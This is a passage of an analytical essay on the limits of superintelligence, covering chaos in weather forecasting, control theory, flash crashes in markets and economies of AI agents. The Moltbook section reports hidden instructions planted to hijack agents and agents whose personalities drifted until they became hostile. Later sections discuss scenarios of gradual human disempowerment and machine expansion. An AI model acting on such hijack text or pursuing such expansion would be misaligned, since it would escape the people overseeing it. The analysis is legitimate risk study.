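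In a detailed reply, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, accepts that the first few frames would be very informative. A superintelligence might work out from them that there are objects, which exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. But later frames of the same apple would add less and less, because they would mostly repeat what it already knew.

Three frames are also too few to test even the simplest law of falling. If the apple's heights are y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the frames are a time τ apart, its acceleration is

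a = (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)/τ²

Any three heights give some value for a. The observer needs at least a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration stays the same.

Watching more apples could make things worse. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but two falling apples move down side by side and do not visibly approach each other. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the attraction is

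F = Gm²/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

This gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure is about ten times too low, but a webcam still couldn't detect the motion. In ten seconds each apple would move about a nanometre towards the other, and a gentle breeze would push it billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with very heavy balls and shield it from moving air.

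Several other explanations would fit the video at least as well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything on the screen. titotal also admits that the article's pictures of an apple and some grass were a trick on readers. They are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

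Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend if "considering" a theory means only putting it on a list of possibilities. Einstein made much of his progress toward general relativity with little new data. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the theory as an example of a discovery that can't be explained as finding patterns in data. One of Einstein's starting points was that a person in a closed box could not tell gravity from steady acceleration, the same ambiguity as in titotal's spaceship. A superintelligence might make that connection too, and much sooner.

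But knowing physics also requires knowing which of the possible theories is correct. Einstein started with Newton's laws, the theory of electromagnetism and centuries of astronomy, none of which appears in a video of an apple. To choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's, astronomers needed to know that Mercury's orbit drifts by an extra hundredth of a degree per century and that the Sun bends starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree. titotal's critique therefore seems right about what the webcam could establish, even if a very capable mind could imagine the correct theory.

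As titotal also says, no real AI would have so little information. A superintelligence built today could start with most of what people have published, including the results of a great many experiments, and it would probably find many things there that people have missed. But it could not look up the result of an experiment that nobody has done. For example, no completed trial has tested whether rentosertib helps people with IPF for a full year, and the first patient in the phase 3 trial began treatment only in September 2026.

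## Weather: how far a better mind can predict and control the world

A superintelligence would not need a new experiment to learn how air moves, because physicists have known the main equations since the nineteenth century. Satellites, balloons and ground stations also measure the atmosphere all day. Weather is therefore a good test of whether enough intelligence would make the world predictable to whoever governs it. If reasoning could predict the distant future anywhere, it should do so where people already know the laws and have plenty of data.

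Weather forecasting has improved steadily but slowly. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best forecasts of large weather patterns were useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

### Chaos and doubling errors

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large differences in the outcome. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who made this idea famous, explained in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982) that measurements never determine the state of the whole atmosphere exactly. Forecasters can't tell which of many nearly identical states is the true one, and those states lead to very different weather.

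Lorenz measured how fast the differences grow by using existing forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Monday's forecast for Tuesday differs slightly from Tuesday's measured weather. ECMWF's model had forecast Wednesday's weather from both starting points, so Lorenz could see how much the difference had grown. From 100 days of forecasts, he estimated that small differences double about every 2.4 days. Estimates from the 1960s had ranged from three to five days, and later work with more realistic models lowered the figure to about a day and a half.

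If errors double every 1.5 days, a starting error e grows to e × 2^(t/1.5) after t days. Suppose the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some level E. It then lasts for

t = 1.5 × log₂(E/e) days

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by 1.5 × log₂10 ≈ 5 days. To see a month further ahead, forecasters would need measurements a million times as accurate, and to see a year further ahead, about 10⁷³ times as accurate. The second figure is hopeless in practice, but this kind of chaos sets no fixed limit on how far ahead they can forecast.

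### Why the true gain is smaller

In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a fixed limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. Errors in the position of a large storm take days to double, while errors in a single cloud double much faster, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud faster still. He estimated that even very good data would allow forecasts of about an hour for individual clouds and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

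Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple version of the argument. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about ten kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are good for seven days. Engineers halve the width of the boxes, but errors in the newly visible eddies double twice as fast, so the forecasts gain only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again:

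7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

As in Solomonoff's timetable, infinitely many steps add up to a finite time, so even endless improvements to the model would extend the forecast by only one week. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow impose such a limit. The recent proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite concerns one special vortex, so it doesn't settle what happens in ordinary weather.

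Experiments with realistic weather models point to a forecasting limit of about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's model many times from slightly different starting states. In one set of runs, the states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the measurements, and in another by only a tenth as much. The smaller differences extended the forecast range by three to five days. Even so, two runs from nearly identical states predicted completely different weather for 8 January 2016, 15 days after they started. One predicted extreme cold over most of the United States and slightly mild weather in northern Europe, but the cold spell actually occurred in northern Europe.

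They described the growth of errors with the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum. The term aε makes existing errors grow in proportion to their size. The term b stands for the errors that thunderstorms and other small-scale processes keep adding, even when the starting state is almost perfect. The last factor stops the growth once the forecast is no better than a random guess.

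A simplified example shows how much b matters. It leaves out the last factor and assumes that errors double every 1.5 days, starting at 1% of the level at which a forecast becomes useless. The right-hand column uses an illustrative value for b, one thousandth of a.

| Accuracy of the measurements | Useful forecast if b = 0 | Useful forecast with a small b |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10.0 days | 9.8 days |
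| 10 times better | 14.9 days | 13.5 days |
| 100 times better | 19.9 days | 14.7 days |
| 1,000 times better | 24.9 days | 14.9 days |
| Perfect | no limit | 15.0 days |

Once measurements are ten times better, making them perfect would extend forecasts by only another day and a half. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) found much the same in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*. They took 12 real cases and cut the uncertainty in steps to a thousandth of its present size. This extended forecasts by four to five days in total, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first 90% cut.

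Smaller weather patterns are harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues estimated that even nearly perfect data would give less than three days' warning of patterns under 200 kilometres across. A government might know a week ahead that a storm was coming without knowing which valley would flood.

Present forecasts have not reached these limits. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large-scale pattern may often spoil a regional forecast before errors from the smallest scales have time to spread. Better instruments and better use of their data could reduce those large-scale errors, so a superintelligence could forecast further ahead than we do now, though probably by days rather than months.

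### What AI weather models achieved

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state, without solving the equations of fluid flow. They repeat that step to forecast further ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them.

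This success surprised many experts. One earlier estimate put the records needed to forecast from past data at 10³⁰ years, on the assumption that a forecaster would search for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. A better method thus got round what had looked like a hard limit, much as Amodei expects AI to do in biology.

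But the AI models are still poor at forecasting extremes unlike anything in their training data. They also don't reproduce the fast growth of very small errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this missing error growth to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. The AI model Pangu-Weather has versions that move forward in steps of different lengths. Forecasts from the 24-hour version were useful for 9.3 days, and those from the one-hour version for only two. The one-hour version had learned from more of the fast changes, and its small errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model.

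Their explanation is that a model can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without following each cloud, which avoids the errors that come with trying. They also trained a model to run backwards, and it "predicted" the previous 6.5 days with useful accuracy. Running a physics-based model backwards makes errors explode almost at once. The AI models therefore work with a smoother atmosphere than the real one. This helps them forecast large patterns but makes them an uncertain guide to how far ahead anyone could predict the real atmosphere.

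### A month of skill, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used one of these models to challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and looked for the starting state from which Google DeepMind's GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed. The method had four steps:

1. Run a two-day forecast and compare it with what actually happened.
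2. Calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect the error.
3. Change all the values slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat many times.
4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and go through the steps again.

At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and the least improved had 77% less. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill at 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual measurement uncertainty, so the adjusted states could plausibly have been the real ones.

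According to Vonich and Hakim, no starting state should produce a month of accurate forecasts if small-scale errors impose a two-week limit. They suggest that these errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. But GraphCast is an imperfect model of the atmosphere, so some of the changes to the starting state may have cancelled out the model's own mistakes instead of correcting the measurements.

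They tested this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather. The four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather takes in one snapshot of the atmosphere, while GraphCast takes two. But the result also suggests that many of the changes suited only GraphCast.

A follow-up paper, Vonich and Hakim's *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), increased the doubt. They left the starting state alone and adjusted a small part of GraphCast for each forecast. By ten days, this reduced the error about as much as changing the starting state had. A close match with the real weather therefore can't show whether the error was in the starting state or the model. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.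 Under this rule, the improvement from changing the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reflects a longer natural limit, because some of it may come from fitting the model too closely to one stretch of weather.

Forecasters can't use the method in real time, because it needs the weather of the following weeks to find the right starting state. A superintelligence might find some of the corrections in advance, since on average they strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics. But when Vonich and Hakim added that average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

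### Control needs a steady supply of information

A government can prepare for weather it can't predict exactly. Forecasters typically run about 50 slightly different forecasts and count how many contain a storm to estimate its probability. Palmer describes how relief agencies use these probabilities to send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster, once the risk passes a level they set in advance.

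To control a system, someone has to push it towards a chosen state, and this also takes information. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much. Lloyd is the physicist who calculated the limits of the one-kilogram computer. They measured a system's disorder by its entropy in bits, which is the amount of information needed to say what state it is in. A light switch that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy. Their result is

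ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_closed is how much a controller that observes the system can reduce the system's entropy, ΔH_open is the most a controller can reduce it without observing the system, and I is the number of bits the controller gathers about the system. Each bit gathered therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit.

Suppose the controller can either flip the light switch or leave it alone. If it doesn't look first, neither choice makes the switch's position any less uncertain. Looking gives it one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the light is off. A button that turned the light off from either position would make looking unnecessary, and the formula counts the resulting reduction in uncertainty under ΔH_open. But such a button erases a bit, so it must release at least the heat set by the Landauer limit.

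A sea wall works rather like the button. It protects a town from many different storms, so nobody has to forecast which one will come. A superintelligence could reduce its need for information by building things that work in many conditions.

Unstable systems need information continually, because uncertainty about them keeps growing. Control theorists worked out the minimum in the data-rate theorem. Suppose a controller knows an object's position to within a width w, and any error doubles each second. If it receives R bits a second, it can divide that width into 2ᴿ parts, find out which part the object is in, and choose a suitable push. Outside disturbances add a further uncertainty d each second, so after one second the width is

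2w/2ᴿ + d

At one bit a second this equals w + d, so the uncertainty grows forever. At two bits a second it equals w/2 + d, and the width settles at 2d. The controller therefore needs more than one bit a second to hold the object steady. In general, if errors grow by a factor G each second, it needs more than log₂G bits a second. When a system is unstable in several independent ways, the controller needs more than the sum of the rates for each.

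Touchette and Lloyd reached a similar result for chaotic systems. Engineers can stabilize some of these systems with very small pushes, but only if they keep measuring at least as fast as the system creates uncertainty. The smallest eddies in the weather change within minutes, so steering all of them would take an enormous number of sensors, even if each push needed little energy.

An intelligence that stops measuring an unstable system therefore loses control of it, however well it reasons. If it knows an object's position to within a centimetre and errors double each second, the uncertainty grows to about ten metres after ten seconds and ten kilometres after twenty. With better reasoning, it could work out exactly how fast the uncertainty grows, but not where in that range the object is. A final measurement a thousand times as precise would delay the loss of control by only ten seconds.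 *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that limits based on information apply to every controller that works without knowledge of the future, including one that learns.

A superintelligence could therefore become isolated from the world without any failure of intelligence, if it lost its sensors or its information arrived too late, as can happen in very fast markets. The theorem does not apply to stable systems, in which errors shrink on their own. It also gives only the minimum data needed for control, and a controller with plenty of data may still be too weak to steer the system.

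### Knowledge scattered among people

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about human affairs in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A central planner would need to know far more than science and statistics contain. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. It is scattered among millions of people and quickly goes out of date. Some of it is unspoken, because people can often do a job well without being able to explain how.

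Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

The economist Oskar Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. This answers the objection that the calculation is too hard, but Hayek's main point was that the planner would not have the right numbers. A stronger reply is that AI could collect local facts from sensors, sales records and conversations, and infer unspoken skills by watching people work. For example, an AI system that reads every shipping schedule would find the half-empty ship.

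That reply seems right about knowledge that leaves a trace, but it works less well for knowledge that doesn't exist until people act. A shopkeeper may not know what customers will pay for a new product until it is on the shelf, and a machine watching the shop wouldn't know either. People may also hide what they know if the planner could use it against them. Even a planner that collected everything once would need a constant supply of new information, as with any system that drifts from its last measurement. A superintelligence could therefore learn much more about an economy than any planner of Hayek's time, but only if it stayed closely connected to the people in it.

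Forecasting contests give some evidence of how much better AI can predict human affairs. The website Metaculus asks people and AI systems to estimate the chances of future events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and that no AI had won the contest before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been about 20 points.

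AI has caught up with professionals very quickly, but a tie doesn't show how much further it could go. The best AI systems may now be about as good as professionals and still improving, or both may be close to the limit of what anyone could know in advance. Unlike the weather, human affairs can also change in response to a forecast. A widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and cause the failure.

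## Machine markets: systems that act faster than the people they affect

In financial markets, computers react to each other's trades in less time than a person needs to notice them. High-frequency trading firms use such computers to buy and sell shares and other assets in large numbers, usually holding each only briefly. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) quotes estimates that fewer than 2% of US trading firms traded this way, yet accounted for 50–80% of the trading on US share exchanges. Part of the economy therefore already runs on machines that people own but can't supervise trade by trade.

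An exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, and fills the best-priced offers first. On the futures exchange studied by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, offers at the same price are filled in the order they arrive, so a tiny difference in timing can decide who gets the trade.

Speed also protects firms from losses. A firm might offer to buy a share at $50.00 and to sell it at $50.01, earning one cent whenever it does both. If bad news arrives, the firm has to cancel its $50.00 offer before another firm sells to it at the old price. Firms therefore put their computers in the same buildings as the exchanges' computers. People write the trading programs and set their limits before trading starts.

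### 18,520 sudden price moves

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that this speed had created a new kind of market behaviour, because people could no longer intervene in time. They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden moves and found 18,520, about 12 per trading day. In an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they counted a move if it met three conditions:

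1. The price changed at least ten times in one direction before it changed in the other.
2. The total change was more than 0.8%.
3. It took less than 1.5 seconds.

A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice something and act on it. Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of price moves lasting more than a second followed a power law, as price changes over longer periods usually do. In a power law, each doubling of size makes a move rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than around 650 milliseconds or sudden rises shorter than around 950. About ten times as many moves lasted 100–200 milliseconds as lasted 900–1,000.

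They concluded that below these times the market becomes "all-machine", and they built a model to explain why prices in such a market would swing so much. In the model, N traders watch the last m price changes and choose from 2ᵐ⁺¹ different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they use little of the price history. With 1,000 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, so about 60 traders share each one and buy or sell together. With m = 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and few traders share one. By the model's formulas, typical price swings are five to seven times larger with m = 3 than with m = 12.

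The match with the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds is striking but proves little, since the data did not show who or what made each trade. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied 5,140 of these moves from four very volatile months and attributed them instead to a US trading rule that protects the best price on each exchange but not the next-best prices behind it. Traders can use an "intermarket sweep order" to sell quickly on one exchange if they also send orders to trade at the best prices elsewhere.

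Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50.00. A's next buyers offer $49.00 or less, while B's next buyers offer $49.99 for another 1,000 shares. Someone selling 1,100 shares may send 100 to B and the other 1,000 to A. The price on A then falls by a dollar or more, although B's buyers would have paid $49.99.

Golub and colleagues found that 68% of the moves began with sweep orders and that these orders made up 87% of the trades in a typical move. In one move in October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and then recovered immediately. Sweep orders accounted for 57 of the 58 trades in that fall.

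Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because sudden rises were as common as crashes. That argument counts only against a rule that affects falling prices alone, and the rule that Golub and colleagues blamed works the same way in both directions. Golub and colleagues' explanation fits most of the moves better, although it left 28% unclassified and doesn't show why traders sent such large orders. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found that liquidity, the supply of people or machines ready to trade, plays the dominant role. So one large order in a thin market may be enough to cause a sudden move without a crowd of interacting machines, though nobody could have stepped in to stop the move in either case.

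### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of automated trading took place on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. Worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

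The fund used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency firms bought those and traded them back and forth, the volume might double. The program would then try to sell 18,000, even though there were no new buyers who wanted to keep them.

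On May 6, 2010, high-frequency firms that had built up about 3,300 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts started selling them at 2:41 p.m., and the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Most of that second drop took about half a second, according to the futures exchange's testimony to the US Senate (Duffy, 2010).

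At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

In the share market, pauses by individual firms made things worse. Many firms had programmed their computers to stop trading after a sharp fall so that people could check what was happening. With those firms gone, some orders reached "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post only because the rules require them always to quote one, and some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Buyers had time to come back before anyone could sell at a worse price when the whole exchange paused, but firms pausing one by one left the remaining sellers with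 fewer buyers.

The fund's role is still disputed. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund's program mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers and did most of its selling after prices bottomed out. The official figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These traders and the slower firms that do similar business never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb what the fund wanted to sell. A crash could therefore happen without any of their programs malfunctioning.

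### Trading halts

American regulators responded by adding more pauses. From June 2010, a large move in a share's price stopped trading in that share for five minutes. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that mistaken trades could also set off these pauses, because a pause began only after a trade had gone through at an extreme price. In 2013 the regulators began replacing this rule with price bands, which prevent such trades. Each band is centred on the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

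Trading now stops across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in one day and the fall happens before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. The old limits started at 10%, which the flash crash didn't reach. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, urged regulators to require brief pauses like its own in every market.

The new halts give people time to think during a large crash, but not during most small ones. The narrowest price band is 5%, while the average move that Golub and colleagues studied was 2.45% and lasted 413 milliseconds.

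### The race to the speed of light

Traders in New York watch prices in Chicago closely, because news about the whole market tends to reach the E-mini first. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a fifth of all trading in a large share fund that tracks the S&P 500 was a direct response to price changes in Chicago. The two exchanges' computers, in the suburbs of Chicago and in New Jersey, are 1,179 kilometres apart. Light needs at least

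1,179 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.00393 seconds

to make the trip, or 3.93 milliseconds. In that time, a trading chip announced around 2012 could have prepared more than 5,000 trades one after another, at 740 billionths of a second each. For traders that fast, most of the delay comes from distance.

| Route from Chicago to New Jersey | One-way time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Optical fibre, April 2010 | 7.25–7.95 |
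| Straighter optical fibre, August 2010 | 6.65 |
| Microwave links, 2011–2012 | 4.2–5.2 |
| Best microwave link that Laughlin and colleagues expected | 4.03 |
| Light in a straight line | 3.93 |

Light travels about 30% more slowly in glass fibre than in air, and cables have to go around obstacles. Microwaves travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, but the Earth's curvature limits each hop to about 70 kilometres, so a link needs about 20 hops between towers, and rain can interrupt the signal. The new fibre cost about $300 million, and Laughlin and colleagues put the total cost of the faster connections, including five years of operation, at more than $500 million. The best link would then be only about a tenth of a millisecond slower than the physical limit.

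Laughlin and colleagues also found that some trades in New Jersey followed price changes in Chicago too quickly for light to have carried the news. Programs had probably begun to predict the Chicago price, or firms had sent orders to both places at once. A program that predicts a price change correctly can trade on it before any signal could arrive.

The speed of light also affects where traders should put their computers. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, considered a trader who bets that two related prices on distant exchanges will move back together. A computer at one exchange sees that price at once but sees the other one late, and its orders to the other exchange arrive late too. For certain sharp price changes, they showed that the best place is somewhere between the two. In the simplest case its distance from the first exchange, as a share of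 the whole distance, is

a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ measure how quickly prices at the first and second exchanges return to normal. If Chicago's prices returned three times as fast as New Jersey's, the computer should be a quarter of the way along, about 295 kilometres from Chicago. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped the best sites for every pair of 52 large exchanges, and many were in the ocean.

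The map shows what its assumptions imply, not where traders have built anything. Two computers, one at each exchange, could carry out any plan set in advance. But neither could prove to its own exchange in real time that the other had made the balancing trade, so the trader might have to set aside much more money. Either way, a market that spans the planet can't act as a single mind that reacts instantly, because light takes 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth.

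### Economies of AI agents

Trading programs do one narrow job, but AI agents can search, negotiate and pay for many kinds of things. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect these agents' dealings with each other to form "a new economic layer" that works too fast for people to oversee directly. They call this layer a sandbox economy, after the closed environments in which programmers test software. They ask whether people design it or it simply grows, and how permeable its border with the human economy is, meaning how much events on either side affect the other.

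In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people want the same holiday flat, and each sends an agent to book it. One cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. The first agent gives way in return for payment in a currency that only agents use, and later spends the money on something its user wants more. A separate currency could make the border between the agent economy and the human one less permeable, because a collapse in its value would not directly wipe out anyone's savings. But the agents still have to book a real flat from a real owner, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless.

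"Virtual Agent Economies" argues that the world is heading for a large, unplanned economy of AI agents, so closely connected to the human economy that something like the 2010 flash crash could spread to ordinary businesses. It also predicts "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents haggle many times a second to get their owners better terms. Early studies suggest that more capable agents get better deals, so people with the best agents could gain at everyone else's expense.

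Faster haggling would help only up to a point. An agent can make a thousand offers in a second, but it can't learn in that second that its owner no longer wants to go to the beach. Like any controller of a changing system, it needs up-to-date information, and here it can get that only as fast as people provide it.

No single company or government controls the border, so making it less permeable would be difficult even if most people wanted to. A company that kept its agents behind a slow border would lose business to companies that didn't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to design the rules together before agents become common. Such rules would be easier to design for payments between banks, which regulators already supervise, than for millions of agents trading small services.

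### Moltbook

Moltbook, the largest public gathering of AI agents so far, is a discussion site that works much like Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments and vote on them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted more than two million registered agents in February 2026 and described the site as having no human users in the loop. Agents there founded a lobster-themed religion, wrote a manifesto and complained about their human operators. Meta bought the site in March.

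Much of this activity was less independent than it looked. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners specify nearly everything, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. People also got past the checks meant to keep them out, and used the site to send spam and hidden instructions meant to hijack agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that early checks on whether an account belonged to an agent or a person were weak or missing. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Wiz whose title calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

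The number of registered agents is therefore a poor measure of how many were acting on their own. Even a post that no person dictated might follow closely from a file that a person wrote. Li's *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found that agents' behaviour depended mainly on that file and hardly changed in response to other agents. This is evidence against the idea that Moltbook's agents had formed a society with its own culture. But some agents are allowed to edit their own files, and in documented cases an agent's personality drifted and it became hostile. An owner who allows such edits may not know how the agent has changed.

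Moltbook is also a poor guide to an agent economy because its agents mostly exchanged text. Agents that spend money or sign contracts would have more effect on the outside world, and their owners would have more reason to watch them.

### Growth without human customers

An economy could in principle grow without selling anything to people. A mine could sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots back to the mine. Binder's fastest-growing robot economy works this way.

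It is less clear why anyone would build it. Companies today invest mainly because they expect people to eventually buy something, and if AI took over most paid work, many people would have less to spend. But other buyers could replace them. Rich owners might reinvest everything they earn, governments might order weapons, and AI agents might spend their own money if the law allowed it.

Competition could push in the same direction. With Binder's doubling times, an economy that reinvested everything would double every 14 months and grow about 380-fold in ten years, while one whose people consumed a substantial share would double every 26 months and grow about 25-fold. A country that gave its people less could therefore become much more powerful than one that gave them more, at least until materials, energy or waste heat limited its growth.

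*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) quotes a similar scenario from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In their scenario, automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they respond faster than companies run by people. Eventually they cover enough industries to sustain "a non-human economy", and humanity dies out. For that to happen, machines would have to do everything from mining to chip-making, which they are far from doing now. The companies would also have to take land, energy or food that people need, and governments would have to let them.

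### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When train drivers strike, the trains stop, so the railway has to listen. If AI drove the trains, the drivers could still complain, but the railway would have less reason to care. If this happened throughout the economy, the government and the army, people could gradually lose influence without any AI trying to seize power.

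People have other kinds of influence, though. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments look after them because they vote and because younger people care about them. People could also own the machines and live on the profits. These protections depend on courts, police and officials respecting them, and today those are people who can refuse an unjust order. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and still serves its citizens well, unlike many other oil-rich governments, but Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil. Its example suggests that people should secure their rights and their share of the machines' output while institutions still need their work.

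In a second reply, about the speed of AI progress, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That is doubtful, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and international trade, all of which need stable governments. If AI weakened those governments badly enough, it could also stall its own development. This makes the smooth version of the scenario less likely, but that is little comfort, since people would suffer from the breakdown too.

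People might also notice the change and stop it. Regulators introduced the first new trading halts within about a month of the flash crash. But prices had visibly collapsed, and everyone agreed that a share in a large company was worth more than a cent. A slow loss of influence would be harder to see, especially if the usual measures kept improving. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in 2019 that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure". The mutual fund's program had a small version of this problem. It measured trading volume instead of what mattered, the number of buyers left, and it sold faster as they disappeared.

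## Hutter's virtual society: a civilisation inside computers

Trading programs and AI agents still deal in shares, flats and money that belong to people. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, imagined software minds that would hardly need to deal with people. His paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. To picture its early days, he suggests filling an online world such as Second Life with computer copies of human brains. The copies would cooperate, compete, invent things and design better computers to run their world.

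Hutter calls these programs insiders and biological people outsiders, and asks what each group would notice if computing power grew explosively. He concludes that perhaps neither would see an intelligence explosion. This scenario isolates a superintelligence from the world more completely than any other in the debate, because the two groups would share a planet without understanding each other.

### Inward and outward explosions

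The society could get more computing power in two ways. In an inward explosion, it turns the same amount of matter into ever better computers, until they are the best that physics allows. In an outward explosion, it turns more matter into the same kind of computer. Today's computer industry grows inward when it replaces the chips in a data centre with better ones, and outward when it builds another data centre.

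An inward explosion would, at least in principle, leave other people's land and materials alone, whereas an outward one would use them up. Hutter expects outsiders to lose any contest for resources with much more intelligent machines. They could flee for a while, but the expansion might eventually approach the speed of light, and then nobody could escape it.

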